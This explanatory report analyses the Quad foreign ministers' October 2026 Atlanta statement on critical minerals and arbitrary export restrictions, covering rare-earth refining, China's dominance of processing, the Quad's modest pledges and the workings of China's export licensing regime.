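# The Quad's October 2026 Statement on Critical Minerals and Arbitrary Export Restrictions

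## The Quad and the refining of critical minerals

On October 31, 2026, the foreign ministers of the United States, India, Japan and Australia met in Atlanta and promised to work together on reliable supplies of critical minerals, raw materials that governments consider economically important and at risk of disruption. They also criticised "economic coercion" through export restrictions but did not name China, as Shalal reported in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (2026).

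The four countries form the Quad, short for Quadrilateral Security Dialogue. It grew out of joint disaster relief after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, lapsed, and came back in 2017. The members have never signed a founding treaty or set up a secretariat, so the Quad has no staff, budget or voting rule of its own. Governments take turns hosting meetings, officials agree on a text, and the ministers or leaders issue it jointly, so any member can keep a sentence out. The ministers' session in New Delhi in May 2026 lasted about an hour and produced four documents, according to *Japan-Australia-India-U.S. (Quad)* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Atlanta session was the ministers' third of the year, according to IANS's *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026).

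No parliament ratifies a Quad statement and no court can enforce it, so each government decides whether to carry out its share with its own laws and money. The Quad has also failed to keep to its own summit schedule. In a joint statement from Washington in July 2025, the Quad (2025) looked forward to a leaders' summit in India later that year. India did not host it because President Trump declined to travel without a US-India trade deal, according to The Star's *Quad foreign ministers fight for relevance in New Delhi*. The leaders met in Manila on November 17, 2026, and issued a joint press release (Quad, 2026). It was their first summit in more than two years, as Dasgupta noted in *‘The Quad isn’t out of the woods’* (2026).

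In *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement*, Dhruva Jaishankar sees much of the Quad's value in the chance for its four members to consult one another. He argues that the group has been working harder on a shorter list of subjects, including critical minerals. In their July 2025 statement, the ministers expressed concern about the exposure created by "reliance on any one country for processing and refining", without mentioning mines in that sentence.

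### Critical minerals and rare earths

A mineral is called critical when a government puts it on a list of critical minerals. In the United States, one of the criteria the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) uses is whether foreign politics, war, protectionism or a jump in demand could disrupt the mineral's supply chain. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey’s Critical Minerals List* gives all 60 entries on the USGS list of November 2025, which range from obscure elements such as hafnium and thulium to common metals such as copper, zinc and aluminum. The definition excludes fuel minerals, although uranium and the coal used in steelmaking are on the list. Other governments keep lists suited to their own industries, so a promise to cooperate on "critical minerals" covers somewhat different minerals in each of the four Quad countries.

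Rare earths are seventeen metals: scandium, yttrium and the fifteen lanthanides. Despite their name, they are fairly abundant in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine are uncommon. The heavy rare earths, which are yttrium and the lanthanides from terbium to lutetium, are scarcer than the light ones, and some are much more expensive as a result. In 2025, a kilogram of oxide cost $1.71 for cerium, a light rare earth, but $239 for dysprosium and about $1,010 for terbium, both heavy. Magnet makers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium so that magnets keep their strength when hot.

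### From ore to magnet

Neodymium, a light rare earth, is the main one in the strong permanent magnets inside electric-car motors and disk drives. Miners at Mountain Pass in California dig it up in bastnaesite, a mineral that contains many rare earths. The mill crushes and grinds the rock, then floats the bastnaesite off in a froth. Drying leaves a concentrate, a powder much richer in rare earths than the ore, with all of them still mixed together.

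Separating them is the hard part. The plant dissolves the concentrate in acid and stirs the solution together with an oily solvent that takes up some rare earths slightly more readily than others. The preference is slight because neighbouring rare earths carry the same charge and are almost the same size. Suppose that one contact with the solvent raises the ratio of neodymium to its neighbour praseodymium by a factor of 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, it takes about 17 contacts to reach 999 parts of neodymium to one of praseodymium, since 1.5 multiplied by itself 17 times is close to 1,000. That is the ideal case for a single pair. A working plant has to pull apart a dozen or more elements and lose little of any of them, so it sends its liquids through hundreds of tanks in series. (Magnet makers often accept neodymium and praseodymium as a blend, which saves one of the harder splits.)

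The product is a pure oxide, which another plant turns into metal by passing an electric current through a bath of molten salt. A magnet maker then melts the metal with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to a fine powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bakes it solid. After machining, coating and magnetising, the block is ready to sell to a motor manufacturer. "Refining" covers the chemical steps from concentrate to pure oxide or metal.

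The United States mines rare earths but depends largely on imports for the refined products. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, a chapter of the USGS's yearly statistics, estimates that US mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide in 2025, second only to China's 270,000. The country exports more concentrate than it imports, yet net imports supplied 67% of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used, and China had supplied 71% of such imports over the previous four years. Net imports supplied 100% of the heavy rare earths, according to Johnston (2026) in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, because although American mines produced ore containing them, no American company refined them in sustained commercial quantities. In the foreword to *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (USGS, 2026), the agency's director, Ned Mamula, recalls that the 1996 edition ranked the United States a close second to China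 in rare-earth production.

The figures showing how far the pattern holds for other minerals vary in quality. The mining shares in the table below come from Johnston for rare earths, Saloum's *Tungsten* (2026) and Stewart's *Graphite (Natural)* (2026). The rare-earth and tungsten percentages are Chinese tonnage divided by world tonnage. Gallium and germanium have no mining share because companies recover them as by-products of processing other materials. For refining, the gallium share comes from Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), and the rare-earth share comes from *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*, a July 2026 release by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The graphite refining share also comes from the IEA. The germanium share has the weakest support. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) names China as the leading producer but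 gives no percentage, since most producers do not publish their output. The table uses a figure that Business Standard (2025) took from a report on 19 minerals, and another common estimate is about 60%.

| Mineral | China's share of mining, 2025 | China's share of refining | Source of the refining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | By-product | 99% of primary metal | Schnebele |
| Germanium | By-product | Above 75% of capacity | Business Standard |
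| Rare earths | 69% | 85% | IEA |
| Tungsten | 79% | No USGS figure | None |
| Graphite (natural) | 82% | Over 90% | IEA |

New American projects and higher Malaysian output reduced China's share of rare-earth refining from above 90% in 2023 to 85% by 2025, though many articles still give the older figure. According to the IEA, rare earths were the notable exception in a year when refining of most minerals became more concentrated. China's refining share is higher for the magnet rare earths alone. The IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share of their mining at around 60%, and the same release, as reprinted by CleanTechnica (2026), puts its share of their refining above 90% and its share of permanent-magnet production at almost 95%. For graphite mining, Stewart's text gives China's share as 82%, but the rounded tonnages in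 the same chapter work out at 78%.

Geology only partly explains China's large share of refining. China has 44 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves, meaning ore that companies can extract at a profit. USGS's *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) records a May 2026 correction of the world total to more than 75 million tonnes, which puts China's share below 59%. China also has about a third of the world's graphite reserves and roughly half of its tungsten reserves. Refining alone explains the least about tungsten, because China also mines nearly four-fifths of it. A country that wants to make its own tungsten powder needs new sources of concentrate as well as plants to convert it into a salt called ammonium paratungstate, and then into oxide and metal.

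### Why refining concentrated in China

Gallium is a clear example of the economics of by-products. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains only about 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so nobody opens a mine for it. A refinery that already turns bauxite into alumina can add equipment to recover the gallium, but the market is small. At the average US import price of $580 a kilogram, the world's primary output of 900 tonnes in 2025 was worth about $520 million. William Oplinger, chief executive of the aluminum producer Alcoa, has said that his company had known for years how to extract gallium. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* quotes him as saying that it could do so at more refineries "if the world needs significantly more gallium and the economics support it". The economics did not support production for most Western producers. Kazakhstan stopped primary production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and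 Germany in 2016. China, which has the world's largest alumina industry, continued. Its plants can now make 1,600 tonnes a year, far more than the world buys, and 700 tonnes of that capacity is idle. Anyone considering a competing plant faces the risk that this capacity could restart and push the price down.

Waste matters more for rare earths. Their ores often contain thorium, which is radioactive, and separation uses large volumes of acid and solvent that have to be neutralised. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after leaks from its wastewater pipeline. Chinese plants worked for years under looser enforcement, and much of the damage fell on nearby people and farmland. It is hard to say how much of China's price advantage came from looser enforcement, because its producers also benefited from low wages and public money.

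The public money is easier to document for graphite than for most of these minerals. In 2025, acting on a petition from North American producers, the US Department of Commerce announced preliminary countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies, on Chinese graphite for battery anodes. The duties ranged from 11.58% to 721.03% depending on the company, as Stewart reports. Such a wide range gives little indication of the typical subsidy, but even the lowest rate implies that the department found support worth more than a tenth of the price. Beijing has also backed the rare earth industry since the 1980s with export tax rebates and state research institutes.

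The size of China's refining industry then helped it grow further. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* mapped 1,506 mineral processing plants in China, against 932 mines, quarries and oil and gas fields (it counted a site more than once if it produced several commodities). So many plants support equipment makers, trained chemists and nearby customers, which a lone refinery elsewhere has to find for itself. The IEA found that only a handful of firms outside China supply key rare-earth processing equipment, often at much higher cost and with long waits. China also banned the export of its rare-earth processing technology in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Investors elsewhere have meanwhile preferred mines. On current plans, rare-earth refineries outside China will be able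 to handle only about two-thirds of the ore mined outside China in 2035, and magnet factories only about a third, so some of the new ore would still have to go to China.

### What the four countries bring

Together, the Quad members have most of what a critical minerals supply chain needs, but in very unequal amounts. Australia has the ore. It mined 29,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, has reserves of 6.3 million tonnes, and is a major source of bauxite. Japan has little ore but a long history in processing and magnets. Masato Sagawa developed the sintered neodymium magnet there in the early 1980s, and Japanese firms remain the main makers outside China. Japan is also one of only two countries besides China that still produce primary gallium, though its 3 tonnes a year are a negligible share of the world total. India has rare-earth-bearing beach sands and a large, inexpensive technical workforce,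 but so far it has made little use of them, mining 2,900 tonnes in 2025, under 1% of world output. The United States mines a good deal, but its larger contribution is demand and capital, including defence buyers who will pay extra for metal from outside China.

Japan was the first of the four to experience the risks of depending on Chinese refining. In September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu, and Japan detained the captain. Within weeks, Japanese importers reported that Chinese rare earths had stopped arriving. The Star and most later accounts state as fact that China halted the exports, but Beijing denied at the time that it had ordered an embargo. China had also cut its export quotas for all buyers in July, before the collision, so Japanese firms would have faced a shortage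 in any case. The timing makes deliberate pressure the more likely explanation, but nobody can prove it from the documents without a published order, and a government challenging an unwritten halt in court would have very little evidence.

Japan started a US$1 billion diversification drive without waiting for the question to be settled. The money paid for stockpiles and for suppliers outside China. Japanese public finance also helped Lynas, an Australian company, to mine rare earths in Western Australia and separate them in Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from more than 90% in 2010 to about 60% by 2026. Japan was still exposed when relations broke down over Taiwan in late 2025 and China again restricted rare-earth shipments to it.

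## What the ministers said and promised in Atlanta

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio received his Quad counterparts, S. Jaishankar of India, Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan and Penny Wong of Australia, in Atlanta shortly after 9 a.m. on October 31. They held the session on the sidelines of a G20 foreign ministers' meeting, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Quad Pledges $85 Million for AI Access, Boosts Critical Minerals Cooperation* (2026). It lasted about 40 minutes, according to 日本時事新聞's *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026), a news article based on the Japanese foreign ministry's publications. The year's earlier sessions, in New Delhi in May and Manila in July, each lasted about 20 minutes longer.

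The ministers covered many subjects in 40 minutes. IANS's *Quad discusses sea tensions, economic coercion* (2026) mentions the East and South China Seas and pressure on supply chains, and 日本時事新聞 adds the Middle East, North Korea and cyberattacks. Officials had almost certainly settled the statement's text beforehand. Soon after the Quad meeting, Rubio hosted the final session of the G20 meeting, as Shalal reported. China belongs to the G20, so the four governments published their complaint about export restrictions while taking part in a forum with the country most readers would assume it was about.

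The ministers issued their statement as the Quad Joint Press Release on Economic Prosperity and Security (the "Atlanta release"). The English version is authoritative, and Japan published a provisional translation. Much of the release covers subjects other than minerals, including online scam centres, ports in Fiji, flood relief in Nepal and exercises for patrol aircraft. The ministers began by calling economic security a pillar of international stability and prosperity, and they recommitted themselves to reliable and open supply chains, but that passage sets out no action. They were more emphatic about shipping, writing of an "absolute necessity" to protect navigation through the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and the Bab el-Mandeb Strait.

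### The complaint about restrictions and overcapacity

In the sentence behind Shalal's headline, the ministers voiced "grave concerns" about economic coercion, "including through arbitrary export restrictions". They also criticised government policies that override market forces, create overcapacity and disrupt supply chains in critical industries. The sentence names no country, mineral or particular restriction, and it does not define "arbitrary". The ministers did not demand that anyone lift a restriction, and they set no deadline and threatened no response.

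Economic coercion means using or threatening trade measures to make another government change its policy. The ministers treated arbitrary export restrictions as one instrument of coercion by writing "including through". Overcapacity is production capacity well above what buyers want at prices that cover costs. In minerals, overcapacity and export restrictions can reinforce each other, even though one creates a surplus and the other a shortage. Idle capacity like China's in gallium discourages competitors from building plants, which leaves buyers without another supplier when China withholds an export licence.

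The ministers did not limit their complaint about overcapacity to minerals, and governments make the same complaint about steel, solar panels and electric cars. In the release, the ministers wrote that the policies result in overcapacity "to disrupt global supply chains". This wording leaves it unclear whether they see disruption as the purpose of the policies or only as their effect.

Japan's account of the meeting, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, differs slightly from the English release. In it, the ministers counted both arbitrary export restrictions and policies that lead to overcapacity as forms of economic coercion. In the English text, overcapacity is a separate complaint. The English version is easier to defend because coercion involves wanting something from another government, and a government can subsidise too many factories for purely domestic reasons.

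Jacob (2026), in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence*, links the wording to all four governments' long-standing worries about China's hold on supply chains. The link is a journalist's inference, though a reasonable one.

### The promises on minerals, chips and AI

The minerals paragraph is about recycling. Under the framework they announced in May, the four governments are already working to recover critical minerals from electronic waste and other scrap, so that they depend less on any single supplier. The ministers welcomed a US commitment of $10 million for recovery facilities in India and Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) countries. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) reports that they also welcomed private investment in waste collection networks, processing plants and refineries. They said they would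 explore simpler import and export procedures for recyclable materials while enforcing existing rules more firmly.

Verbs such as "welcome" and "explore" commit the ministers to very little. Ministers who welcome a payment are praising a decision someone else made, and a government can keep a promise to explore a change without changing anything.

The $10 million pledge, made by a single government, is also small. Japan's diversification drive after 2010 was a hundred times larger. In May, the four governments said they aimed to mobilise as much as $20 billion in public and private support for mineral supply chains, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026). That is 2,000 times the pledge, but it is a target and includes projects already under way.

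The ministers promised to launch a new effort to find chokepoints in the supply chains for semiconductors and AI hardware before a disruption exposes them. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that losing one halts production further along. Jha and 日本時事新聞 both go through the release item by item, but neither reports a budget, a deadline, an agency in charge, a plan to publish the results or how far down the supply chain the search will go. If the search stops at chip factories and their equipment, it will miss the refined gallium and germanium that some chips need.

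The ministers also said they intended to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance for access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific, partly through a body called the Quad SI Accelerator. EconoTimes found no funding source, project list, schedule or breakdown by country in the text.

"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the Trump administration now uses as a name for AI. The menu on the White House page carrying the Quad leaders' November release lists "Lead the World in SI" among the administration's top priorities. The State Department used the same term that month, according to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026). The term could easily mislead, because AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people. According to a footnote to the Atlanta release, "SI" refers to artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan,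 so the three governments could sign up to the programme without adopting the American name.

The table below shows how firm each supply-chain item is, based on the accounts by Jha, EconoTimes and 日本時事新聞.

| Item | Status | Money | Date | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering minerals from electronic waste and scrap | Already under way | Only the US sum in the next row | None reported | The four governments jointly |
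| Recovery facilities in India and ASEAN countries | US commitment, which the ministers welcomed | $10 million | None reported | United States; no agency reported |
| Private investment in collection, processing and refining | Welcomed | No amount reported | None reported | Private companies |
| Simpler border procedures for recyclable materials | Intention to explore | None reported | None reported | None reported |
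| Finding chokepoints in chip and AI supply | Commitment to start | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Access to trusted AI | Stated intention | Over $85 million | None reported | Quad SI Accelerator, among others |
| Quad Business Leaders' Forum | New announcement | None reported | None given in Atlanta | None reported |
| Meeting of export credit agencies | Scheduled | None reported | November 18, 2026, in Tokyo | The four agencies |
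| Quad Fuel Security Forum, on oil reserves and fuel stocks | Already held | None reported | September 2026 | The four governments jointly |

The $10 million, all from the United States, is the only minerals item with both a sum and a named payer. None of the three accounts reports new minerals money from Japan, India or Australia. The AI pledge is more than eight times as large but less firm, because the ministers expressed only an intention and did not say how much each government would pay.

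The minerals promises are also narrower than the framework they belong to, which is meant to guide investment in mining, processing and recycling, according to a May fact sheet from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Atlanta the ministers reported progress only on recycling. Recycled scrap still has to be refined, and refining is where the four countries are weakest. For that step, the ministers welcomed private investors and offered whatever part of the $10 million goes to refining.

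### How the wording has changed since July 2025

The ministers have complained about mineral supplies since at least July 2025, but they have changed their wording. The table compares their four texts with the one the Quad's leaders issued in November 2026.

| Text | Wording on restrictions | Are minerals part of the complaint? | Is overcapacity? | New measure on minerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, July 2025 | "abrupt constriction" of supply | Yes | No | Quad Critical Minerals Initiative |
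| New Delhi, May 2026 | "arbitrary export restrictions" | Yes | No | Framework for the initiative |
| Manila, July 2026 | None | No complaint | No | None |
| Atlanta, October 2026 | "arbitrary export restrictions" | No | Yes | $10 million for recycling facilities; study of border procedures |
| Manila, November 2026 (leaders) | "arbitrary export restrictions" | No | No | None |

The 2025 text is the most specific about minerals. In it, the Quad ministers worried about non-market policies on critical minerals, certain products made from them, and the technology for processing them. The concern about technology corresponds to China's 2023 ban on exporting its rare-earth processing technology. The ministers wrote of an "abrupt constriction", which describes what happened to buyers without saying who caused it. They did not yet use the phrase "arbitrary export restrictions".

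In May 2026, the ministers used the phrase when they objected to "arbitrary export restrictions, price manipulation, and disruptions particularly on critical minerals" in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad Foreign Ministers’ Meeting Joint Statement* (2026), the official text from New Delhi. The change from "constriction" to "restrictions" matters because supply can shrink for many reasons, but only a government can impose an export restriction. The ministers also stressed "the need to avoid reliance on any one country", a more general version of their 2025 warning about refining.

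The ministers published nothing about export restrictions on critical minerals in July 2026. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (2026) consists of a few short paragraphs supporting the region's own institutions, and "economic prosperity and security" appears only in a list of shared priorities. But Japan's accounts of all three ministerial meetings in 2026 include concern about export restrictions on critical minerals and other goods, according to 日本時事新聞, so the omission should not be read as a retreat. One government's account of a conversation is weaker evidence than a text that four governments approved, but it suggests that the ministers raised the matter in July and left it out of a document on another topic.

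Compared with those three texts, the Atlanta release contains four new things: the complaint about overcapacity, the search for chokepoints in chip and AI supply, the $10 million, and the study of border procedures. (Jacob dates the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative itself to May 2026, but the ministers launched it in July 2025. What they announced in May was its framework.)

The ministers also removed minerals from the complaint and now mention them only in the recycling paragraph, so the sentence about arbitrary restrictions covers any product, including chips and the machines that make them. They dropped the phrase "price manipulation", which had implied that somebody was setting prices on purpose, whereas a country can end up with overcapacity without meaning to. The earlier aim was to avoid relying on any one country. In Jha's paraphrase, the aim is now to rely less on any single supplier,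 which could be a company.

Some of this may be editing. The New Delhi text was a full joint statement covering topics from Myanmar to undersea cables, and officials often shorten agreed language when they reuse it. But the Atlanta release was specifically about economic security, so lack of space does not explain why its main complaint no longer mentions minerals. The ministers have not given a reason for the change.

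### The leaders' summit in Manila

In Atlanta the ministers looked forward to a leaders' summit but gave no date for it, as Jacob noted. President Trump met Prime Ministers Anthony Albanese of Australia, Narendra Modi of India and Sanae Takaichi of Japan in Manila 17 days later, on November 17. In their joint press release, the leaders wrote, "We express grave concerns about economic coercion, including through arbitrary export restrictions." They repeated the first half of the ministers' sentence almost word for word but left out the second half, on overcapacity.

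The leaders also wrote that they were "securing critical supply chains", without saying which ones or how. Six items follow, on a business forum, AI, maritime surveillance, undersea cables, cybersecurity and terrorism. The release does not contain the word "minerals" or any mention of the recycling money or the search for chokepoints. The leaders scheduled the Business Leaders' Forum for early 2027 and affirmed the importance of the SI Accelerator, but did not mention the $85 million.

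Washington was preparing for high-stakes talks with China at the time, according to Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026), so diplomatic caution could explain why the release left out minerals and overcapacity. But cautious leaders would have had at least as much reason to cut the sentence on export restrictions, which they kept. It is at least as likely that the release was a short list of announcements and that officials had no new minerals measure ready.

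Trump said more about minerals than was in the release. He announced that the four countries had signed several agreements on critical minerals and rare earths so that no single foreign supplier could coerce any of them, according to Hilotin's *Quad's big critical minerals push* (2026). This is only loosely true. Hilotin lists two agreements from May 2026, the Quad framework and a separate one between India and the United States. The United States had also signed bilateral minerals frameworks with Australia and Japan in October 2025. Hilotin writes that the four countries signed the Quad framework, but the ministers wrote in their joint statement only that they were pleased to announce it.

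The only new document signed by all four Quad members was the San Francisco Declaration. They and six other countries signed it on November 15, two days before the summit, at a retreat of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative for supply chains in AI, chips and minerals. As The Hitavada describes it, the declaration is about identifying and protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. It commits the signatories to cooperate on the security of AI supply chains in general and does not appear to include any purchase, loan or production target for minerals. The summit's release contains no new minerals agreements among the four leaders, though Trump's remark could be read to mean that they concluded some in Manila.

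Trump also told reporters that the United States would catch up with China in rare-earth production. "We're going to catch them within 10 months, they say," he said. He did not say who "they" were. Ten months from the summit is September 2027, and the production figures do not support a date that early. American mines would have to produce more than five times their 2025 output to match China's that year, and the country would still need somewhere to refine the ore.

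## How China's export controls on minerals work

A magnet maker in Texas or Osaka that needs Chinese dysprosium has to wait for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to approve the sale. MOFCOM issues export licences under the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers dual-use goods, meaning products with both civilian and military uses. In December 2024 the government merged its older lists of these goods into one and introduced detailed licensing regulations.

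The ministry adds a mineral to the list by publishing a short announcement, often jointly with the customs administration. Each announcement lists specific products, so part of the trade in a metal can remain unrestricted. The gallium entry covers the metal and seven compounds, including the gallium nitride and gallium arsenide used in some chips. The antimony entry covers antimony oxide only at a purity of 99.99% or more, which excludes the ordinary grades used in flame retardants.

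### Applying for a licence

The Chinese exporter submits the application, but the foreign buyer has to supply much of the paperwork. The application includes the sales contract, a technical description or test report, information about the importer and the final user, and an end-user and end-use certificate. The final user declares in the certificate what it will make with the material and promises not to change the use or pass the material on without the ministry's permission. This is awkward for a trader who buys gallium to hold in stock and does not yet know who will use it.

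Officials consider national security, the sensitivity of the product, the destination, the final user, the intended use and the exporter's record. They can involve other ministries. The regulations give officials 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide after the ministry formally accepts the application. Under China's general law on administrative licences, time spent on inspections, tests and expert reviews does not count towards the limit. If the ministry refuses, the exporter can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and cannot be appealed in court.

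An individual licence normally allows one export to one final user within a year. A general licence lasts up to three years and allows repeated exports to one or more final users, but only exporters with their own working compliance system can get one. For a factory that buys every month, a general licence removes most of the waiting, although the ministry still decides who receives it and can revoke it.

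The ministry has said that it approves all compliant applications for civilian use in good time, but it has also linked licences to other matters. On October 15, 2026, two weeks before the Atlanta meeting, its spokesperson He Yadong offered to keep facilitating rare-earth licences for Europe and hoped that Europe would reciprocate by helping to resolve licensing cases involving Chinese entities, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The request shows that the ministry sees licences as part of a wider negotiation, which is hard to reconcile with a purely technical check on who is buying what. It does not prove that officials hold back European licences to get something in return.

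### Licences, bans, quotas and technology controls

Under a licence requirement, exports remain legal but each sale needs approval. Germanium shipments to Germany have needed licences since 2023. Under a country-specific ban, officials must refuse sales to one destination while still approving the same product for others. A quota limits the total tonnage exported to all buyers. China used export quotas for rare earths until the end of 2014, including during the 2010 dispute with Japan. It now limits how much its companies may mine and refine instead.

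Controls on technology and equipment work more slowly. They make it harder to build refineries outside China, but don't stop minerals such as dysprosium from leaving the country. China's 2023 ban on exporting its rare-earth processing technology, for example, may matter more in ten years than an export licence refused today.

A new licence requirement can stop a factory even if the ministry approves every application. Suppose a magnet maker in Europe keeps six weeks' stock of dysprosium and its deliveries spend five weeks at sea. A new control takes effect on the day the ministry announces it. Cargoes already at sea keep arriving for five weeks, so with its stock the factory can run for eleven weeks. The next cargo arrives after sixteen weeks, because the exporter takes two weeks to collect the documents, the ministry takes nine to review them and shipping takes five. The factory therefore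 stands idle for five weeks.

If the ministry had given four weeks' notice, the exporter could have kept shipping while it applied, and the gap would have been one week. Once licences arrive regularly, the delay does not necessarily reduce yearly tonnage. But buyers who cannot predict the next review will want to hold more stock, and when many order extra at the same time, they make the shortage worse.

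### The measures from 2023 to 2026

Global Trade Alert's *China* page, part of a database of trade measures, links to an inventory of 49 Chinese actions on critical raw materials since 2023, including some that eased restrictions. The table lists the main mineral controls and their announcement numbers.

| Announced | Number | Took effect | Products | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2023 | 23 of 2023 | August 1, 2023 | Gallium and germanium | All |
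| October 20, 2023 | 39 of 2023 | December 1, 2023 | High-grade artificial graphite, natural flake graphite | All |
| August 15, 2024 | 33 of 2024 | September 15, 2024 | Antimony, equipment for superhard materials | All |
| December 3, 2024 | 46 of 2024 | Same day | All dual-use goods for military users; gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite for anyone | United States |
| February 4, 2025 | 10 of 2025 | Same day | Tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum, indium | All |
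| April 4, 2025 | 18 of 2025 | Same day | Samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium, yttrium | All |
| October 9, 2025 | 55 to 58, 61 and 62 of 2025 | Partly the same day; the rest never | Five more rare earths, equipment, technology, battery materials, foreign-made goods | All |
| January 6, 2026 | 1 of 2026 | Same day | All dual-use goods for military users and uses | Japan |

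The ministry gave buyers four to six weeks' notice of its first three measures. It gave none for the next three, so exporters to every country had to stop shipping and apply for licences from the beginning.

The first clause of the December 2024 announcement bans exports of any dual-use good to American military users or for military use. Under the second, officials refuse "in principle" to license exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials (chiefly synthetic diamond) to any American buyer, and they examine graphite sales more strictly. The announcement also makes companies in third countries liable if they pass such goods on to the United States.

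China's stated reasons are much the same throughout. The announcements speak of protecting national security and interests, and from the antimony measure onwards most also mention international obligations to prevent the spread of weapons. The ministry's spokespeople have been a little more specific:

- On gallium, germanium and graphite, they said that such controls are common internationally and do not target any particular country.
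- On antimony, they gave the same answer.
- On the December 2024 measure, they accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and using trade as a weapon.
- On tungsten and the other four metals of February 2025, and on the seven rare earths that April, they pointed to military uses and non-proliferation.

Gallium nitride goes into radar, antimony into ammunition, and samarium-cobalt magnets into missiles, so China has a military reason to control these minerals. But the timing of most of the controls suggests that it also meant them to affect its trading partners. The ministry announced the gallium controls three days after the Netherlands published new limits on exports of chipmaking machines. It announced the December 2024 ban a day after Washington tightened its own chip controls, the February 2025 licence requirements on the day a new US tariff took effect, and the April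 licence requirements two days after President Trump announced much larger tariffs. The antimony controls had no such obvious trigger.

### The measure against Japan

The January 2026 announcement followed a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025, Prime Minister Takaichi told Japan's parliament that a Chinese attack on the island could create a situation threatening Japan's survival, the legal condition under which Japan may use force. When China's ministry announced the measure, its spokesperson cited Takaichi's remarks, national security and non-proliferation as the reasons, but no Japanese trade measure.

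The announcement bans exports of all dual-use goods to Japanese military users, for military purposes, and for any other user or use that would help raise Japan's military strength. As with the American ban, a company in a third country is liable if it passes Chinese dual-use goods on to Japan in breach of the rule.

The second clause against the United States singles out particular minerals, whereas the Japanese measure covers everything on the dual-use list, but in principle only for military purposes. The ministry said civilian users would not be affected. How far that holds depends on how the phrase about military strength is read, because it could include or exclude a company that makes both cars and aircraft parts. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in February 2026 the ministry put 20 Japanese entities,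 including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify the final users and uses of their purchases, and it put others on a stricter control list. An exporter cannot use a general licence to supply a company on the watch list and must submit a risk assessment with each application.

Global Times reported that Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82% in the first half of 2026. A fall that large is hard to explain by military orders alone, since most dysprosium goes into civilian motors. Slow licensing of civilian buyers is a plausible cause, but the import figure doesn't show whether licences were refused or delayed, or whether companies were using up stock.

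### The October 2025 package

On October 9, 2025, the ministry published six notices that made up its broadest set of mineral controls yet. Two cover superhard materials (Notice 55) and lithium batteries with artificial graphite anode materials (Notice 58), according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). The other four cover rare earths. Notice 56 controls equipment and supplies for processing them. Notice 57 adds holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven metals that already needed licences. Notice 62 controls technology for mining, separating, smelting, magnet-making and recycling, and forbids Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign projects in these fields without permission.

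With Notice 57 in force, the only rare earths outside the controls would be lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium, according to Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths*. This list leaves out promethium, which is radioactive and too scarce in nature to matter much to trade. The ministry left the two main magnet metals, neodymium and praseodymium, uncontrolled but controlled magnet additives such as dysprosium.

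Notice 61 was the novelty. Earlier controls applied mostly to goods leaving China, whereas Notice 61 would require companies outside China to ask Beijing for permission before shipping certain goods from one foreign country to another. The English translation of MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) gives three situations in which a foreign exporter would need a licence:

- The product is a listed magnet, magnet-bearing part or sputtering target made abroad, and listed Chinese rare earths make up 0.1% or more of its value.
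- A foreign factory made a listed product from Chinese rare earths using Chinese technology for mining, separation, smelting, magnet-making or recycling.
- The listed product itself comes from China, and the foreign company is sending it on to another country.

A sputtering target is a disc or plate of very pure material. A chip factory bombards it with ions, which knock loose atoms that settle on a silicon wafer as a thin film.

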